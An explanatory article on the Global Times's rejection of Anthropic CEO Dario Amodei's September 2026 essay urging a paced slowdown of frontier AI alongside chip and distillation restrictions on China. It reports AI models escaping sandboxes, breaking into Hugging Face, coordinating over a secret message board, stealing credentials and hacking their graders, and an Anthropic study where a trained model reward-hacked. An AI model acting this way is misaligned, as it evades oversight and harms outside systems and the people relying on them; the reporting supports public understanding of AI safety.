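# Chinese state media's rejection of Anthropic's September 2026 call to slow AI development

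## The events before 12 September 2026 and the parties to the exchange

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In it he asked the AI industry to slow the improvement of its models and the US government to tighten its restrictions on China. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day. On 13 September Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. By 14 September the Global Times, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, had run an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at holding back Chinese AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). On 14 September President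 Donald Trump dismissed the idea of a slowdown, saying the United States was ahead of China and should stay there. China's Foreign Ministry criticised fearmongering about AI.

Amodei wanted what he called "pacing", which meant slowing the growth of models' capabilities without halting their training, so that safety work could keep up. More than a thousand people at AI companies had endorsed "pacing" in July. American complaints about Chinese AI companies had begun even earlier.

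### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, meaning a profit-making company with a social purpose written into its charter. Amodei (2026) describes that purpose as building AI systems that are "steerable, interpretable and safe" on the website where he published his November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The New York Times likewise wrote that he co-founded the company to build AI securely and carefully, in a report that Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes.

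Amodei has a standard explanation for why Anthropic builds a technology it fears. He argues that if careful developers stay out, the world either loses the benefits of AI or leaves it to "authoritarian powers", but that building too fast is reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to show that a careful company can also succeed commercially, so that rivals begin to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". Rivalry with authoritarian states has thus been part of the company's account of why it exists since before anyone proposed a slowdown.

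Anthropic's plan has worked commercially. Dave Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was beating OpenAI. When Anthropic asked everyone to slow down while it was in the lead, commentators in several countries predictably asked what it stood to gain.

Anthropic's relations with Washington were less comfortable than the Global Times's coverage might suggest. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks over the summer to comply with American export controls.

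### The Global Times

The Global Times belongs to the People's Daily, the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee. The Global Times's Chinese edition, Huanqiu Shibao, began in 1993 and attracted a mass readership in China with foreign news and nationalist commentary. The English edition, written for foreigners, began in 2009. The two editions often publish the same editorial in translation, but an article in one does not always appear in the other.

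Chinese official comments vary in authority, a distinction that foreign reports tend to overlook. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson speaks on the record for the government. A People's Daily editorial speaks for the Party leadership, which uses the form sparingly. Commentaries under house pen names, such as "Zhong Sheng" for foreign affairs, rank below those editorials, and Global Times editorials rank below all of these. The Party owns the Global Times and supervises its editors, so the paper is very unlikely to run a sustained campaign against official policy. But its editorials do not commit the government to anything, and it has long used stronger language than Chinese diplomats do. They are decent evidence of which arguments the Party is content to see in circulation, but weak evidence of what Beijing has decided or would accept in a negotiation.

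### Five terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, and the companies that build them. Most of these companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access.

By contrast, anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. One example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a common estimate that open-weight models run perhaps three to six months behind the frontier. Safety advocates worry about these models because users can sometimes remove the safeguards, and developers cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

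Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A company might give a leading model a million mathematics problems, keep the worked answers and train a cheaper model to imitate them. Developers routinely do this with their own models. The United States and China are in dispute over companies distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

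Export controls are government limits on selling goods abroad, such as the US restrictions since 2022 on which advanced AI chips the American firm Nvidia may sell to Chinese customers. Officials can also apply such controls to a model, as Anthropic's summer suspension shows.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Until July 2026, most examples were hypothetical or came from laboratory tests.

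Anthropic had taken positions on several of these matters before September. In late July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and others signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google added their names later. Anthropic did not sign, but three days after the letter it published its own position, which the programmer Simon Willison summarised on his blog. Amodei denied that he had ever sought a ban on open weights. He warned of authoritarian governments building models stronger than American ones and called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations". He had therefore made one of the requests about China in his September slowdown essay publicly about six weeks earlier.

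### From the June warning to the July petition

Anthropic first raised the idea of slowing down in a blog post on 4 June. The company argued that AI was getting faster at improving AI, and that the world would be better off if it were able to slow AI development or halt it for a time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) discussed the post alongside a report issued a day earlier, in which OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules. Anthropic's post was motivated by the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable successors. In research published that month, Anthropic reported that Claude already wrote the large majority of the code going into the company's codebase.

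An accident in July made the subject more urgent. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well they could exploit vulnerable software in an environment cut off from the internet. The models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. No one at OpenAI had told them to do this, and for several days no one there knew about it. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own and went to the police before it learned who was responsible. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers called this the first real-world case of loss of control, and adds that the immediate damage was limited but that a hospital or power grid might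 have fared much worse.

Later findings made the episode look less like an ordinary security lapse. In late August, two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research published an analysis after six days of work on OpenAI's premises. They found that thousands of AI agents had collaborated through a secret message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) quotes researchers as saying that better security alone would not prevent a repetition as agents grow more capable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the break-in as a security problem, but later recognised that the models had turned to misaligned strategies, ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks.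 An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI still ranks the case as the most severe of its kind that it has found among its models. Amodei later gave the incident and recursive self-improvement as his two reasons for wanting a slowdown.

The petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. It is a short statement by employees of frontier AI companies. They write that their employers believe they may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools. The petition had 1,171 signatures after about a day and 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories include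 Amodei, several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* names Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI as the organisers and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text as companies.

The petition's signatories wanted a way to slow AI development later, with a neutral party to check that everyone was doing it, but they did not ask any company to slow down. "They don't want a pause," Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan after talking to many of them. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted somewhat more. He wrote beside his signature that the labs should start designing these mechanisms before the government got involved.

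The petition also doesn't mention China. Its signatories refer to the competitive pressure on "each company—and country" but do not request export controls or mention distillation. Amodei used the petition's title phrase in his essay and linked to its website, but he went further in two ways. In July he had signed a request for the ability to slow down, and in September he wrote that companies must actually do so. He also combined the slowdown with restrictions on China, and the Global Times attacked this combination.

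Politicians were also using the phrase by early September. On 4 September the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety wrote a letter to the companies, not the federal government. They said coordinated efforts to pace the frontier were "likely the only mechanisms" able to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. In a second post he said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that this was "not a marketing stunt", and that executives and senior researchers speak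 more mildly to the press than they do in private.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend), replied within an hour and a half that Coxon was right about what people at Anthropic believe. He estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Charles Mok, 2026) reproduces a count of 172 million views for Coxon's first post by 17 September.

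Little of this was new. Noah Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) lists earlier departures over safety, including Geoffrey Hinton's from Google in 2023 and Daniel Kokotajlo's from OpenAI in 2024. Smith says he cannot explain why Coxon's drew so much more attention, but suggests that the Hugging Face attack or an AI's recent solution of a famous open problem in mathematics may explain it. He also cites a large 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5 to 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. Hubinger's number is similar, but it is considerably more alarming because it covers only the next ten years, while the survey's questions were not limited to that period.

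Mok fairly objects that all such figures are personal guesses, with a somewhat arbitrary percentage and period, and that they mostly harden the opinions people already hold. They have limited value as forecasts and are more useful as evidence of sincerity. The man who resigned in protest had little reason to improve his former employer's image. He described a fear that senior colleagues shared in private, and one of them promptly confirmed it in public. This makes it harder to treat Anthropic's talk of danger as pure salesmanship, but it doesn't establish why Amodei attached requests about China to it.

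Politicians reacted within days. Barack Obama urged Democrats to take up AI risk, and Senator Bernie Sanders began drafting a bill that would ban superintelligence and impose prison terms of up to 20 years. Bloomberg reported that Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down. Amodei's essay came out hours later.

### The distillation accusations

On the day Coxon resigned, three American security agencies published an accusation against China's leading AI companies, following months of similar accusations. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling their models on a large scale. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the same accusation on behalf of the government, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*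 (2026). In July, Beijing accused American companies of training their models on Chinese ones, according to an AFP report in the Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

The September document, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), is more detailed than anything before it and names six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they allege that these companies have taken billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, evaded regional restrictions by buying access through grey-market resellers, and made the practice the core of their development strategy. They say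 Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the value of the distilled data.

The agencies write that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which means only that Beijing probably knew about it, not that Beijing ordered it. Some of the dates in the document also do not fit. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek kept releasing new versions of V3 through 2025, which may explain the discrepancy. The error is careless for a document meant to settle a factual dispute, but it does not disprove the wider accusation.

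All six companies allegedly targeted Claude, among other models. Anthropic therefore had a commercial grievance against Chinese developers, which the US government had endorsed four days before Amodei's essay appeared. That same Tuesday, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models.

Beijing replied on 9 September. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who attributed China's progress in AI to its own technological strength. The ministry told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", and the Commerce Ministry also responded to the charge. Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet later that month and were likely to discuss AI. Mao called for closer cooperation on AI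 among all parties, which was much milder than what the Global Times published within the week.

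## Anthropic's call to slow down and what it asks regarding China

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on his personal website on 12 September. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) notes that he wrote in a personal capacity, but the essay commits Anthropic to a specific measure, so it is reasonable to treat it as company policy. In it, he argues for slowing down, proposes a three-step plan and makes a set of requests about China.

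### Two reasons for slowing down

Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, which he sees starting across the industry, including at Anthropic. He thinks that, if left unchecked, it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results, and that companies should therefore pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

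His other reason is the July break-in at Hugging Face. He accepts that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but the agents' behavior worries him. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the software that graded them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also doesn't see the incident as OpenAI's problem alone, because other companies, including Anthropic, had had similar but less severe ones.

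These reasons depend on each other. The break-in is evidence that current training methods can produce dangerous behaviour, and he expects recursive self-improvement to increase capabilities before anyone has fixed those methods. The botnet forecast is his most specific claim and the least supported, since he presents it as a worry and offers no calculation. The forecast covers March to September 2027, so it is too early to judge.

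*Anthropic CEO 万字长文* (新浪网, 2026), a Chinese account of the debate from the portal Sina, lists the main objections. The journalist Brian Merchant, for example, still saw no credible chain of steps from recursive self-improvement to destruction. His objection is a fair reply to talk of extinction, but it has less force against the botnet scenario because the July attack already included several of the steps.

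### What the extra time is for

People have proposed pausing AI since at least 2023, when an open letter called for a halt to the largest training runs. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then, because no one could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models can do both, so researchers can now observe the failures they want to prevent.

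One example is an Anthropic experiment, which the essay links to and *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) describes. Researchers deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments that they knew a model could game. By the end of training, the model cheated in 40 percent of attempts, and in 78 percent of the environments it cheated more than 5 percent of the time. In simulations it also escaped from its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it), took login credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key, much as OpenAI's models had done in reality.

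Amodei concedes that Anthropic's recent incidents arose partly because the company failed to filter out some faulty training environments, and that researchers understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside a model. He compares their current methods to an fMRI scan of a brain and estimates that a focused effort could greatly improve them in one to two years. Checking training environments and inspecting models take a lot of work, and a company that releases a new model every few months is tempted to cut them short.

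Amodei believes an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. It would also give the public time to debate how to use the technology. But he says the slowdown should not cause the companies to lose their commercial advantage or the United States to lose its lead in AI. Most of what he asks regarding China follows from that condition.

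### The three steps

Amodei's first step is to put embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, inside every frontier AI company. His example is METR, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees. At Anthropic, Vonk reports, they would have desks, badges, company laptops and a contractual right to publish what they find. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive or commercially sensitive material, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable.

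Anthropic committed to this step immediately and alone, and asked governments to require it of other companies. The rest of the plan consists of requests. Puel (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that no AI lab had previously committed to such unilateral measures, but calls them modest. Vonk considers it a weakness that Anthropic chooses the evaluators, writes their contract and keeps some power to redact.

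Anthropic promised to let outsiders watch how it builds models, which would make a later promise to slow down verifiable, but it did not say how much it would slow down itself. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down on their own if they really thought their models were dangerous. Amodei wants everyone to slow down together because he thinks a company acting alone would lose ground to competitors without making the industry any safer.

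That is the purpose of his second step, in which frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. One proposed mechanism is a capability checkpoint. For instance, if tests showed that a model could break out of common sandboxes, its developer would have to certify its alignment to a matching standard before releasing it.

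Competitors who meet and agree to slow down look like a cartel, so Amodei asks the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law. OpenAI asked Congress that same week whether a coordinated slowdown would violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute.

In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. According to Sina's account, Amodei arranges the possible agreements in order of difficulty:

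- a ban on plainly dangerous uses such as biological weapons, which he thinks may be achievable
- common testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he considers hard but just about possible
- a full pause, which he considers almost unrealistic in the near term because the incentive to defect is too great

He compares the speed limit to SALT, the negotiations in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their nuclear missile launchers. He admits that checking another country's training runs would be much harder than counting missile silos.

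Critics complained that the plan contains no dates, no definition of "slow" and no method of verification. The first two complaints are fair, but the third is only partly fair, because embedded evaluators are a method of verification, at least for American companies. Amodei offers nothing comparable for Chinese companies, and Beijing is unlikely to accept METR's staff inside DeepSeek on Anthropic's recommendation.

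### The requests about China

Amodei says American companies' slowdown should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If they slow down by more than this lead, he argues, Chinese projects that are not slowing down will pull ahead.

In a passage reproduced in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He argues that projects associated with the Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Even if those projects avoided the risks, he writes, they would put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

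Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks this argument is asserted more than demonstrated. Different countries could lead in benchmark scores, cyber defence, robotics and factory automation. Drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains, which a better model does not provide. He adds that a large American lead might make Beijing think its time to act is running out, and so provoke the conflict the lead is supposed to deter.

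Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that it will obey the Chinese state. This is his weakest objection. Amodei's passage covers both the possibility that Chinese developers lose control and the possibility that they keep it and gain a military advantage. The objection about drones is harder to answer, because Amodei does not say how large a lead would have to be, or how long it would have to last, to amount to military domination.

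Shultz objects to the words "carefully preventing". He points out that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China are unconcerned about alignment, and that the American record does little to support the suggestion that Americans are careful. Amodei's essay supports the second point, since it cites the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic as a reason to slow down.

Amodei wants the United States to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as Stan (2026) quotes him in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The equipment ban matters because China could eventually use the machines to make advanced chips itself. Amodei also asks for a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. A ban on chip exports alone would not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power abroad to train a model.

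His remaining requests, which concern the models themselves, are for a crackdown on "unauthorized distillation by companies in authoritarian countries" and stronger security at AI companies. *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), published by the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), cites a Reuters report that he also wanted tighter protection of model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run. Together, these requests cover the main ways a Chinese developer might catch up using American technology, but they would not limit research that Chinese companies do themselves on chips they already own.

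Amodei says any agreement with Beijing would need rigorous verification. Guancha reports his warning that China could gain a geopolitical advantage if the United States greatly restricted its own AI in the belief that China would do the same, and China did not. He adds that, at least in the near term, a global slowdown should protect the lead of the United States and its allies. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes from the Global Times, concluded that Amodei was openly trying to widen the American lead.

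### Why he combines slowing with restrictions

A simple calculation shows why Amodei sees the restrictions as part of the slowdown. The numbers are hypothetical and are not his. Suppose the United States leads China by 8 months, measured in months of progress at the normal pace. American companies then halve their pace, making 6 months of progress over the next 12 months. At the end of that year, the American lead is the original 8 months plus those 6 months, minus China's progress over the year.

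| Chinese progress during the year | American lead at the end |
|---|---|
| 12 months (no slowdown) | 2 months |
| 6 months (China slows equally) | 8 months |
| 4 months (China slows more) | 10 months |

If China continues at full speed, slowing down for a year would use up most of the United States' lead. American companies could make as little as 4 months of progress that year and still be level with China at the end of it, but they could not do the same the next year. If China makes only 4 months of progress, American companies could stop for a year and still be 4 months ahead. Anything that slows China, whether a treaty or a shortage of chips, therefore gives American companies more room to slow down. Amodei asks for both a treaty and chip controls, but for him chip controls have the advantage of not needing Beijing's agreement.

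Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two. But if China does not slow down and the United States delays a given level of capability by longer than its lead, China will get there first. In the example, that lead is 8 months. Sina's account gives scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, of 158 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and converts the gaps into roughly 4 to 10 months. Even 10 months is less than Amodei wants, so his plan depends on slowing China. This is evidence against the suspicion that he added the China passages only to please Washington.

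But the calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, even though Amodei says that Chinese companies distil American models. To the extent that they do, a slower American frontier would also slow China, and the United States could slow down more than the table suggests. The calculation also leaves out how Beijing might respond. Controls that widen the lead this year may prompt China to invest more in its own chips, or to refuse the verification that Amodei's third step requires.

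### From January to September

Puel writes that in January, eight months before the call, Amodei already described AI as an existential risk but considered it fundamentally impossible to slow or stop its development, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down. In his essay that month, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei also complained about earlier campaigners who "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them".

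By September he thought he had the evidence. He still expected autocracies to continue developing AI, but where in January he had seen this as a reason not to slow down at all, he now saw it as a limit on how much to slow down. He continued to support restrictions. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk he had said that export controls and his worry about an AI race "aren't really opposed", and in May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI.

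### The CBS interview

The day after the essay appeared, Amodei told CBS News that the "exponential" growth of AI was a warning sign (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*). He had no firm answer to the "toughest dilemma" of what to do if China carried on, a remark that Qi (2026) repeats in the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. He said that in the long run all sides should agree on a speed limit for AI, but that everyone has an incentive to get ahead and the military advantage is very large. He did not know whether an agreement was possible but thought they should try. Guancha pointed out that he did not name China in the excerpt CBS had released, and that CNBC had placed his remarks in the context of competition with China. Shultz quotes him as saying elsewhere in the interview that he has "a hawkish position on China",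 and also that the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI to make biological weapons, because "even the Chinese don't want that".

Shultz found that last remark insulting, but it does show that Amodei was confident of getting only limited cooperation. A ban on AI-made biological weapons is the easiest agreement on his list, and it would not slow the development of AI models.

### The endorsements

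Altman and Musk replied on X within hours. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development, called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea, and said "we will do the same". OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his old warning that artificial general intelligence is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, issued a statement of support. Its members include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke.

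The agreement was remarkable because these people had spent years attacking one another, sometimes in court, but it is weak evidence that they supported the requests about China. Altman's reply dealt with pacing and evaluators, and Musk's three words could refer to the whole essay or only its title. Of the two, only Altman promised anything, and his promise covered only the evaluators, who do not by themselves slow anyone down. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days before the essay. Nvidia sells the chips that Amodei wants to keep out of China.

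Supporters also went quiet once backing the call became politically risky. Trump called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy" on 14 September. Grech wrote that three days later, neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position they had endorsed.

### What the November essay kept and changed

Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which is mostly about American legislation. He proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing the frontier more generally. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he lists other voluntary measures it had taken in line with these principles.

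He now describes his third step as American coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", the same combination that drew objections in September. The September outline proposed coordinating with "authoritarian governments" in general, "to the extent this is possible". The new wording names China and sounds less doubtful, perhaps because Washington and Beijing had since agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which he welcomes in a footnote.

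The bills he supports suggest that "holding the line" did not mean moderating his demands or being content with the existing controls. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three, which are more specific than September's general requests: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. As introduced, MATCH would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, AI Overwatch would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to China, and Chip Security would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location.

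His use of the American lead changed more. In September he treated it mainly as a limit on how far American companies could slow down. In November he used it to answer people who oppose any safety rules for fear of China. According to Mowshowitz, he argued that the United States has other ways to restrain China, that it must weigh the fear of Chinese competition against the need for safety, and that its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

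Anthropic's CEO still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In early December he said he would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, but he warned against the United States delaying alone, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). This concession is smaller than it sounds, because in September he had thought such a freeze almost unrealistic.

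## The Global Times editorial and the articles that followed it

The Global Times answered Amodei within about a day with *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), a commentary in Chinese of five short paragraphs whose headline means "Aiming at China's AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script". The Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the capital's Party committee, reposted it on the afternoon of 13 September. The Global Times published four longer articles in English by 18 September, and over those five days its accusation shifted from national rivalry towards company profit.

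Reuters called the commentary an editorial, but the Global Times labelled it a *kuaiping* (快评), or quick comment. The paper's formal editorials are called *sheping* (社评), and a quick comment presumably carries even less official weight. Huanqiu's *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁”* (2026) quotes a formal Global Times editorial from 23 July that likened the difference between Chinese and American AI to that between nuclear energy and nuclear weapons.

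### The commentary's four claims

The commentary first claims that the essay looks like a "rational voice" on global AI safety, but that close readers will find many hidden clauses for containing China. The writer lists three: the ban on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, the crackdown on distillation, and better protection of model weights.

Amodei stated his requests about China openly, and the Global Times's own experts soon complained about how explicit he was. The commentary also omits nearly everything in the essay that suggests he was sincere, including the break-in at Hugging Face, recursive self-improvement and the embedded evaluators. A Chinese reader who knew only this text would not learn why Amodei said he was worried. His requests about China do not show that the worry was insincere, since someone can believe that AI is dangerous and also want to hold China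 back.

The writer's second claim is that Amodei wants to use technical barriers and a monopoly on rules to contain Chinese AI, preserve Washington's dominance of advanced technology and shut China out of the global governance of AI. Amodei's essay gives good support to the part about containment. He wrote that his measures, done well, would hold China back enough to "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years, a sentence that the Global Times quoted the following day. This goes further than keeping the existing lead, and he said American companies should slow down only as far as that lead allowed.

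The part about governance is harder to defend. The commentary itself describes Amodei's plan as first seizing China "by the neck" (卡脖子, the usual Chinese phrase for cutting off a vital technology) and then seeking conditional talks on slowing down together. Someone who wants talks with China, even from a position of strength, is not trying to exclude it altogether. A stronger objection would be that companies in democratic countries would write the standards first and China would have to accept them later. This follows fairly directly from the order of Amodei's steps, but the writer does not argue it.

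The commentary takes its headline from its next charge, that the plan is a "quiet AI Cold War". The writer also calls the plan hypocritical and short-sighted, and says it has the same origins as Pax Silica, a US-led initiative in which partner countries cooperate on supply chains for AI and chips without China. The comparison with Pax Silica is reasonable for the plan's chip controls, which also depend on keeping technology within a group of friendly countries. It works less well for the rest of the plan. Amodei had himself cited a Cold War precedent, the SALT talks, but he chose it because two enemies had agreed on limits.

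The last claim is the only one about safety. The writer argues that China is one of the largest and most open suppliers in the world's AI ecosystem, so cutting it off would greatly increase the cost of trial and error and the danger of losing control of AI. The commentary doesn't explain how this would happen. Perhaps researchers in a divided industry would repeat each other's mistakes because neither side heard about the other's accidents. But Amodei was asking the United States to withhold chips, machines and models, and he wanted common safety testing with China if possible. Withholding chips might also reduce the number of developers able to train a dangerous model.

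The claim is more convincing as a political prediction that a government under a technology embargo will become less willing to share information or admit inspectors. The writer concludes that "pacing" without China has lost its meaning. Amodei came close to this view in his "toughest dilemma" remark to CBS.

### The Chinese text and the Reuters report

Most English-speaking readers read the commentary through Reuters, because the Global Times does not appear to have published an English version on its website. Reuters' translation, which The Straits Times carried, is mostly accurate, though several phrases are less vivid than in the original.

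| Chinese phrase | Literal meaning | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| 冷战剧本 | Cold War script | "Cold War playbook" |
| 遏制中国AI发展 | contain China's AI development | "curb China's AI development" |
| 规则垄断 | monopoly on rules | "regulatory monopolies" |
| 静悄悄的AI冷战 | quiet AI Cold War | "silent AI Cold War" |
| 失控隐患 | hidden dangers of losing control | "risks of loss of control" |

"Curb" is milder than the original Chinese verb, *ezhi*. That verb is also the standard translation of "containment", the American policy towards the Soviet Union, so it evokes the Cold War by itself. The Chinese word translated as "playbook" means the script of a play or film, so unlike the English word, it suggests that Amodei and his supporters were performing. Anadolu Agency's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*, a Turkish report of 14 September, used "Cold War tactic". It also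 described the text as a commentary and the Global Times as an organ of the Communist Party.

The omissions matter more than the choice of words. Partway through its attack on Amodei, the Chinese text says that the rapid development of AI has "indeed" brought safety risks, ethical hazards and crises of lost control that are a problem for all of humanity. Reuters and Anadolu both left this out. Without it, the Global Times seems to be dismissing the danger, when it was disputing Amodei's proposed response. Reuters also left out the reference to Pax Silica, which would have shown readers that the Global Times saw the essay as part of existing American policy.

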